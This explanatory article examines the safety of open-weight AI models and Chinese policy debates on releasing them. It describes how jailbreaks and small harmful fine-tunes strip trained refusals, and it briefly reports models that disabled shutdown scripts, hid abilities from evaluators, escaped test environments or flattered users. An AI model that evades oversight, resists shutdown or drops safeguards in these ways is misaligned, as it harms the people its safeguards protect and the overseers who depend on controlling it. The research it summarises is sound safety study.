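# The safety of open-weight and pre-trained AI models

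## Open weights, base models and what release changes

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, uses billions of them to predict what comes next in a text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run, copy and change the model without an account or the developer's knowledge. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet.

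A model's safety in use depends partly on its weights and partly on the service around them. Publishing the weights separates them from that service. The stages of a model's development determine which protections are in the weights and which are in the service.

### From pre-training to a hosted service

In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, also called parameters. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) places the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best closed models.

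DeepSeek began by pre-training the model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, adjusting its weights to make it better at predicting each next token. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

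Pre-training produces a base model, or pre-trained model, which already contains most of the finished model's knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 90.1 out of 100 on MMLU, a standard exam with undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. But a base model only continues text, so when given a question, it may write an answer or it may write more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. For this exam, DeepSeek put five solved examples before each question, which makes an answer the likely continuation.

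Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first learned from high-quality examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce what all the specialists could do.

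Safety training also happens after pre-training. DeepSeek's plain-language account, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, says the company uses "specialized safety data" at this later stage. During pre-training, it relies on filters to remove hate speech, pornography, violence and similar content from the raw text. OpenAI followed the same order with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that during post-training the company taught the models to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice.

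The remaining stage happens outside the weights, when a developer builds a product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The operator of such a system can filter every request and answer, watch for abuse and close accounts. These protections, called service-side guardrails, run on the provider's computers and are not part of the weights.

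A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained model but none of the service built around it. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* has fifteen weight files of four to five gigabytes each. The download also includes a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a template for laying out conversations, a licence, and a usage policy of 201 bytes, about a sentence or two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger, with dozens of weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each, plus folders of code for encoding text and running the model. Neither download contains the training data, the training code or any of the guardrails that run on a developer's service.

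### Base and instruction-trained versions

Some developers publish the base model too. DeepSeek offers V4-Flash-Base as a separate download alongside the finished V4-Flash, a smaller model than V4-Pro. Much of the dispute over open-weight models concerns how easily someone can remove the refusals from a finished, instruction-trained model. That question hardly arises with a published base model, because it has had no refusal training. The main protection a base model can have is a lack of knowledge about whatever the developer managed to keep out of the pre-training data.

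A base model is awkward to use, which deters casual users a little but does not delay a competent team for long. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes how one team took the public weights of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters, and put it through eight stages of their own post-training, running the reinforcement learning on 8 to 32 machines. The work was ordinary engineering, and the recipe is published. Whoever does the post-training also decides what the model will refuse, so that decision passed from the original developer to the new team.

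### Open-weight and open-source

People often call all of these models "open source", and DeepSeek does so itself. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a higher bar in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An open-source AI system must give everyone the freedom to use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to provide three things:

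- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The definition lets a developer withhold data that it cannot share, but requires a complete description of that data. "Open source weights" must also come with the code and data information behind them, so a permissive licence is not enough. DeepSeek publishes its weights and the code for running them under the MIT License, one of the most permissive licences, but its models are still only open-weight by this definition. In a presentation on the definition, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, listed OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI and excluded Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral. *Frontier Open-Weight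 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise classes most of the leading models that the public calls open source as open-weight.

The extra openness helps outsiders audit a model, because they can look up what went into it, but it matters much less for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that access to the weights is key to repurposing a model, whatever else the developer withholds.

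### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. In its simplest form, one step of it is

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ (theta) is the full list of the model's weights before the step, and θ′ is the list afterwards. L(θ) is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the outputs the trainer wants on the chosen examples. The gradient, ∇L(θ), has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the step size, and the minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2, and η is 0.01. The new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The computer updates all the weights together in this way, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

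Pre-training and post-training use more elaborate versions of the same rule, with other losses and far more data. A developer who teaches a model to refuse and a stranger who later teaches it to comply are doing the same arithmetic on different examples. The stranger can choose any loss L and learning rate η, and needs only the weights θ, which an open release supplies. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they perform the update themselves and can inspect the examples first.

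### What release changes

Once a model's weights are public, people can run it without the developer's service-side guardrails. OpenAI warned in the gpt-oss model card that businesses building on the models may need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in OpenAI's own products. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

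People can also alter the weights themselves. This goes beyond clever prompting, which works on closed models too. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so that a defence can only raise the cost. (Trained refusals, as it turns out, cost rather little to undo.)

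A model's size offers some protection. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This protection is limited, because one capable group can alter a model and pass the result to everyone else. Some strong models are also small enough to run on modest hardware, such as gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

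The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, limit how fast they send requests, investigate suspicious activity and cut off access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping the most capable models closed, concludes that the developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. A licence can still forbid harmful uses, but the developer will struggle to enforce it on users it cannot see. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited. If nobody can observe how people use open-weight models, a shortage of reported disasters is weaker evidence of their safety than it would be for a hosted service. Tse and colleagues concede, however, that even the provider of a closed model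 has only a narrow view of what its customers finally do with the outputs.

Finally, nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are released. A developer can withdraw an update to a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which rolled out on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

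Before launch, the automated evaluations of the update generally looked good and a trial with a small group of users went well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Every user reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, so the company could limit the damage by replacing the model for all of them.

OpenAI has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b. It states in the model card that after release it can neither add further mitigations nor revoke access. In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over three million a month. If someone found a flaw like GPT-4o's in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, urge people to switch and take down its own download page, but the existing copies would go on working. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release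 as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely much more on testing before release, the kind of testing that missed the problem in GPT-4o.

### Why developers publish weights

The clearest examples of the benefits of open weights come from research. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references, which requires comparing a base model with its post-trained versions. Closed models have no public base version. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. It also follows three of them, from the OLMo and Apertus families, through each stage of post-training, which is possible because the developers released the intermediate versions. Casper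 and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Closed developers benefit too, because they often adopt protective techniques that others developed on open models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025).

Another attraction of open-weight models is that an organisation can run them on its own machines, which keeps sensitive records in-house and works even where the internet connection is poor. OpenAI singled out global health as a field where privacy and cost could make open models especially useful. Local use is private because the developer cannot see what the user is doing, which also troubles safety researchers.

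Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model for a language or profession that the original developer had no commercial reason to serve, and they can build on it without paying for pre-training. Tse and colleagues add the political argument that open weights spread the ability to develop, examine and govern AI beyond a few wealthy companies and countries. The monetary value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software, where the estimated gains are large.

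## What Chinese experts say about open models

In April 2024, the safety organisation Concordia AI published a report on open-sourcing foundation models responsibly. Foundation models are large, general models that other people adapt for their own purposes. DeepSeek-R1, which made Chinese open-weight models famous abroad, came out nine months later, so Chinese specialists were discussing how to release such models safely before their country became known for releasing them.

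Officials and security scholars have since joined the discussion. Hardly any of them want to end open release, but they disagree about where the danger comes from and whether restricting models would reduce it much.

### Three versions of a national framework

Much of the official thinking appears in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a guidance document from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards for AI under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The committee published Version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since.

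The framework has no legal force, but parts of it can become binding quickly. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that TC260 took only four months to draft a list of the standards that version 1.0 would require. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that version 3.0 is like a ruler that regulators can measure companies against (华侨网, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

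Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025, was the first to treat open models as a separate subject. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee kept the structure of the first version, classified risks more finely, and added principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, and attribute the new attention to how quickly Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models.

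TC260 named two dangers in version 2.0. One is that a defect in an open base model can spread to everything people build on it as they fine-tune and deploy it. The other is deliberate misuse, because open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'"

The committee's remedy was stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer understandably find this unsatisfying. Better assessment might catch an accidental defect, but it would not stop a criminal from retraining a sound model. Elsewhere in version 2.0, TC260 recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training set, which is more useful against criminals. The committee proposed this to prevent weapons misuse in general, but it matters especially for open models because anyone who downloads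 the weights gets a model with the same gap in its knowledge.

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, the committee compares open and closed models directly, under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. It lists these weaknesses:

| | Weaknesses of the safety mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Closed models | The vendor designs them alone; the rules are opaque; outsiders struggle to audit them; users cannot adjust them; they judge context poorly |
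| Open models | People can remove, weaken or bypass them; nobody can update or repair every copy |

Two of these complaints concern the same property, which is whether users can change a model's safeguards. A hospital that wants its model to discuss overdoses frankly needs to be able to adjust the safeguards, and anyone who can adjust them can also remove them. TC260 does not say how to allow this for hospitals while preventing it for criminals. The update problem is a disadvantage of open weights with no counterpart among the closed models' weaknesses, and it makes the defects described in version 2.0 harder to fix once they have spread.

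Most of the new material in version 3.0 covers other topics, especially AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. TC260 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant a backdoor in them, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

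Wen's interviewer said that version 3.0 also prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open-source models, which would extend the framework from the people who publish models to those who use them. The effect depends on who is downloading, because a Chinese company has to consider its regulator, while a criminal abroad has no reason to consult guidance from a Chinese standards committee.

### The Tsinghua essays

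In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), a collection devoted to the danger from criminals and terrorists. It followed talks in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) contributed six essays. They agree that the threat is real, but their remedies have little in common.

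Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, favours the most restrictive policy. Sun would bring highly capable models into multilateral export controls, which are agreements among countries to limit trade in sensitive goods. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rent computers to train large models. Governments would also require their own open-source companies, institutes and communities to keep supervising the models they release. This last proposal is difficult to carry out because developers cannot supervise copies on other people's machines, a problem TC260 described six months later.

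Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, is more concerned that groups misusing AI benefit from the open ecosystem while their victims suffer the harm. Such a group may combine an open model, a commercial platform, an anonymous online community and the black market, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the result. Lu proposes a binding convention based on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The convention, which could govern only future releases, would set minimum standards for the safety review of open-source models, with regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply.

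Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, thinks the debate over open and closed models is too simple. Xiao accepts the common criticisms of open weights, including that capabilities spread faster than institutions adapt. But Xiao argues that closed models don't eliminate misuse either, and that they concentrate power in a few large companies, which is itself a systemic risk. Xiao thinks the danger comes from the fast, uncontrolled spread of certain capabilities rather than from openness itself.

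So Xiao would base how openly a model is released on its capabilities. Models that offer general reasoning and programming help could be open, while those with proven abilities in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or in advanced deception, would be restricted. Before releasing any weights, the company would test what non-specialists could do with the model and bring in outside experts. It could then widen access in stages, from researchers to the public, and could hold back the weights until safety research had caught up.

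This scheme is sensible as long as the capabilities can be separated. That is difficult in programming, because the skill needed to find and fix a software flaw is close to the skill needed to exploit it. A developer cannot easily release weights that have one skill but not the other.

Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that regulation should focus on capability. Qi argues that an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only when laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online, all at the same time. Qi therefore wants governments to work on institutions, coordination between regulators and technical safeguards before they impose broad limits on the spread of AI, which would also hurt poorer countries. The argument is stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, because someone attacking a computer network doesn't need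 a laboratory or controlled materials, so there are fewer other ways to stop them.

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, wrote an essay on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists relied on strict control of materials, making states answerable for everyone within their borders, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Controls on materials have no good equivalent in AI, because models, data and computing power are spread throughout the civilian economy. Zheng would keep the agreement among major powers, with China and the United States drawing up a list of forbidden uses and then widening it through the United Nations. This is much less restrictive than the export controls Sun wants, and it leaves open how anyone would enforce a ban on uses that nobody can observe.

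Li Qiang, a specialist in military law (not China's premier), describes China's existing domestic approach as a combination of government regulation, company responsibility, industry self-discipline and public reporting. In July 2025, for instance, 18 companies disclosed their safety practices under an industry pledge. Li also recommends identity checks, access controls and continuous monitoring, all of which stop working once someone downloads the weights. Li's recommendation to limit the deployment of high-risk models could also apply to open models if someone acted on it before release.

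### How good is the evidence of danger?

The essays offer more evidence that AI can help dangerous people than that open-weight models in particular can. Xiao relies on two sets of tests. In the first, OpenAI and outside experts examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and found that without safeguards it helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than an ordinary search did. In the second, from December 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, asked three models from 2024 about a laboratory task relevant to making a pathogen and got fairly accurate guidance. Of the four models tested, only Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had open weights.

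These results support the claim that a capable model lowers the barrier of knowledge, but they do not measure how much further public weights lower it. Xiao also concedes that much of the writing on misuse by non-state actors, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes possible routes to harm more than documented cases.

Sun cites three cases. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. In 2021 a young man set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after weeks of talking to a chatbot he had set up as a virtual girlfriend, which encouraged his fantasies. In 2023 Islamic State's media arm published a guide to using generative AI safely. Sun does not connect any of these to an open-weight model, and describes terrorists'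 use of language models so far as scattered and experimental. Sun does say that extremists could turn to the dark web to obtain models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed.

This evidence is fairly thin, even considering how hard it is to observe open models in use. The case against open weights therefore rests mainly on the developer's loss of control after release. That loss is well established, but it is not well established how often it determines whether an attack succeeds. The Tsinghua authors mostly assume that it will matter more as the models improve.

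### The case that openness helps

Chinese arguments for openness often start with economic development and address safety later. The safety argument is that outsiders can inspect open models. With the weights, they can study a model's internal workings, repeat one another's tests and try out fixes. The independent safety research on DeepSeek-R1 is solid evidence that they can do this. TC260 complains that closed models have opaque rules and are hard for outsiders to audit, which is also an argument for publishing weights, although the committee does not draw that conclusion.

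Being open to inspection makes a model safer only if somebody inspects it and the repairs reach the people who use it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails, suggesting that too little inspection is being done. This is an admission from inside the system, since 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists Wang's centre among the organisations that helped to write the framework. By TC260's own account, open models are weakest at getting repairs to users.

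The benefits of openness may still outweigh the risks when many capable people use a model and have reasons to maintain it, as with widely used open-source software. The comparison is limited because a programmer can read source code and see what a faulty line does, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's trillion weights.

The argument about power depends less on technical claims. If a handful of companies control the best models, they also decide what everyone else may ask, what it costs and which countries get access. Xiao is among those who consider this dangerous. TC260 lists as an AI safety risk that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. A Chinese official who has watched the United States restrict the sale of advanced chips sees this as a security question, though an American reader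 might consider it trade policy. No foreign government can take back a downloaded model, so from this perspective the permanence that alarms people worried about misuse is an advantage.

Qi extends the point to developing countries, where heavy restrictions could suppress legitimate innovation and widen the technological gap. Lu wants to help these countries build their own governance capacity and develop models in their own languages, but also notes that malicious groups can settle where governance is weak to escape investigation. Open models would reach such countries immediately, while the capacity to police their misuse would take years to build.

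Most of the arguments for openness show that closed models have drawbacks, but not that these outweigh the damage a dangerous open model could do. For the most capable models, there is not yet much experience to judge from. Wen proposes a "dynamic balance" instead of a general answer, with safety requirements that tighten when the risk of an innovation turns out to be high and relax when it is low. This works well for a service that a company can change quickly, but with open weights the decision to tighten has to come before the release.

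### Xi Jinping's speech

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a closely watched ranking for web programming, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. The next day Xi Jinping, China's leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling on the world to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

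Newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal* took this as an endorsement of open models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* disputes that reading, as does Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, which examines the wording of the speech. Xi set out four views on AI development. The first was openness, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also predates the models it now seems to describe. It goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing technology in a much broader sense.

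Webster, a China scholar at Stanford University, concludes that the Chinese government has embraced open models without deciding how to balance them against control. The government habitually pairs development with security. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition of development, and China's main regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on both.

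The text of version 3.0, published two months after the speech, supports this reading. The safety framework took up the half of the speech that Western newspapers noticed least. TC260's guiding principle is to strengthen risk awareness and ensure security and controllability, which repeats Xi's second view almost word for word. The framework's passage on preventing loss of control also calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, the same measures that CNAS quotes from the speech.

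### Whether Beijing will restrict releases

Some analysts expected restrictions even before Xi spoke. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and had given only selected organisations access. Shen (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thought China might make "the same calculation as the US" once its own models became comparably dangerous. It might then find them too dangerous to release, especially as open models. Reuters reported in the same week that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release.

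Webster was more doubtful in August and gave several reasons why the government had held back. Open models bring Chinese technology into products around the world, attract talent and investment to young companies, and undercut the prices of American rivals. They also help companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Officials are probably less worried about the political threat of dissidents using uncensored models than foreigners often assume. The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone trying to reach a mass audience inside China would still have to use closely monitored platforms.

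Webster thinks cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. An American and British government analysis rated the offensive abilities of the leading Chinese models well below those of the top American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Officials in Beijing might also change their minds if someone showed that a model could help to create a pathogen. Even then, they could demand filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of a ban, though refusals are the weaker of the two safeguards in an open model.

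Webster also reports an argument from Chinese experts that following close behind the leaders is a form of protection. If American models are about six months ahead, the Americans should encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to stop the next open release. This assumes that the warning comes early, that officials recognise it, and that the gap leaves them enough time to act. That time shrinks as Chinese developers catch up, and The Strategist mentions estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from a model like Mythos. An incident with a closed American model would also not show what happens when anyone can modify a model with the same ability.

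CNAS argues that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will sometimes set even a well-timed threshold at the wrong level. An open model that passes a faulty threshold can then spread widely.

The government made its first concrete move on 16 October 2026, when the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled exports. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Officials described the change as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the additions, 23 concern AI. They cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets one program use another over the internet, according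 to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Under the draft, a foreigner may use a controlled Chinese model on a Chinese company's servers, but the company would need permission to transfer the model itself, including as a download. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

On 22 October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download at about the same time. These events are more consistent with the targeted response Webster expected than with a general crackdown, although two registrations under a draft rule are limited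 evidence.

It is also unclear how much the new controls are meant to improve safety. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes a draft aimed at the highest-ranked models, and a model's rank reflects its commercial and strategic value at least as much as its danger. The draft's cybersecurity entries are closer to the concerns of TC260 and the Tsinghua authors. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model that programs well can do some of both, so the controls' effect will depend heavily on whether the officials who handle registrations test the models or only read the forms.

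## Which safeguards travel with the weights, and why they are weak

TC260 complains that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models. Some of those mechanisms are not included in the download, and the downloader can change the rest.

| Protection of a hosted model | Where it is | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Provider's servers | Gone, unless the new operator adds some |
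| Monitoring for misuse | Provider's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks, usage limits and bans | Provider's accounts | Gone |
| Inspection of customers' fine-tuning data | Provider's servers | Gone |
| Patches and withdrawal | Provider's servers | Old copies keep working |
| Trained refusal | Weights | Present until someone trains it away |
| Missing knowledge | Weights | Present until someone teaches the model |

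Missing knowledge is the harder of the last two to undo, but in most downloaded models trained refusal does most of the protecting.

### The same weights with and without a service

Users who run DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 outside the company's service lose some protection, and DeepSeek has measured how much. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, gives results for the weights alone and for the weights behind the "risk control system" that screens traffic on DeepSeek's servers. The company wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to cybercrime, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions without the screening and 8.5 per cent with it.

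The difference was far larger when DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. R1 alone then gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent for the screened version, which rejected most of the requests. DeepSeek-V3, a model without R1's long reasoning, gave unsafe answers 36.4 per cent of the time without screening. So the strength of trained refusal varied a great deal even among one company's models from 2024 and early 2025.

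Screening also raised R1's rejection rate on the plain questions from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent, although DeepSeek prefers safe, informative answers to rejections. Even so, the company advises businesses to add comparable controls to any service they build on open weights, much as OpenAI does for gpt-oss.

### The experiments of 2023

Jailbreaks leave a model's weights unchanged, but fine-tuning alters them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how little fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the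 share of answers that scored 5.

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid safety training that Meta and OpenAI had put enormous effort into. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, at a cost of less than $0.20. The same ten raised Llama's rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent in five weight updates, and a hundred examples raised it to 80 per cent.

The fine-tuned models also complied with requests quite unlike the examples. Ten examples cannot teach a model about fraud, malware and nine other kinds of prohibited use, so it must have learned about them already, and the fine-tuning only had to make it more likely to use what it had learned. More generally, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), safety training lowers the probability of harmful output without removing the ability to produce it, which the model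 acquired in pre-training.

### A few tokens deep

A year later a group with the same lead author looked for where in a reply safety training makes its difference. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base models with their post-trained versions, one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At position k in a reply it is

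D_k = Σ_v p(v) · ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability the post-trained model gives v as the next token, and q(v) is the probability the base model gives it. Both models are given the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the reply. If they assign the same probability to every token, D_k is zero.

In an imaginary example, the vocabulary has two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. At the first token of the reply, the post-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. If the post-trained model gives 0.60 and 0.40 further into the reply, and the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

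The researchers paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and measured the divergence at each token of that answer. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards for both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Once a reply had begun to comply, the post-trained model predicted the rest of it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

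Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers started the base model's replies with short refusals like these, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the wording, without any safety training. When they started a post-trained model's reply with the beginning of a harmful answer, the chance that it would go on to produce harmful content rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

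Ordinary training encourages this. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so the grader has little to penalise later in the response.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training concentrates on the start of a reply. If a model gives the desired next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The first word of a refusal might have a p of 0.1, for a push of 0.9. Once the refusal is under way, even a base model can predict how it continues, and if p is 0.99 the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that when p is close to 1 late in the reply, the late tokens contribute almost nothing to the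 gradient. But they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended language, so learning is probably less concentrated at the start than the proof implies.

Harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training mainly in the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at these tokens, and the model's predictions for them changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

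Alignment is shallow because of how developers usually train models, and they can train them differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but proposes a design that moves much of the change to a stage where the model assesses the request before deciding how to respond. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. Deeper changes should help against attacks that manipulate the opening words of a response, but they are less reassuring against someone who holds the weights, because that person can train on the later tokens too.

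### What retraining costs

The usual estimate for training a model with N parameters on D tokens is 6ND arithmetic operations. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more.

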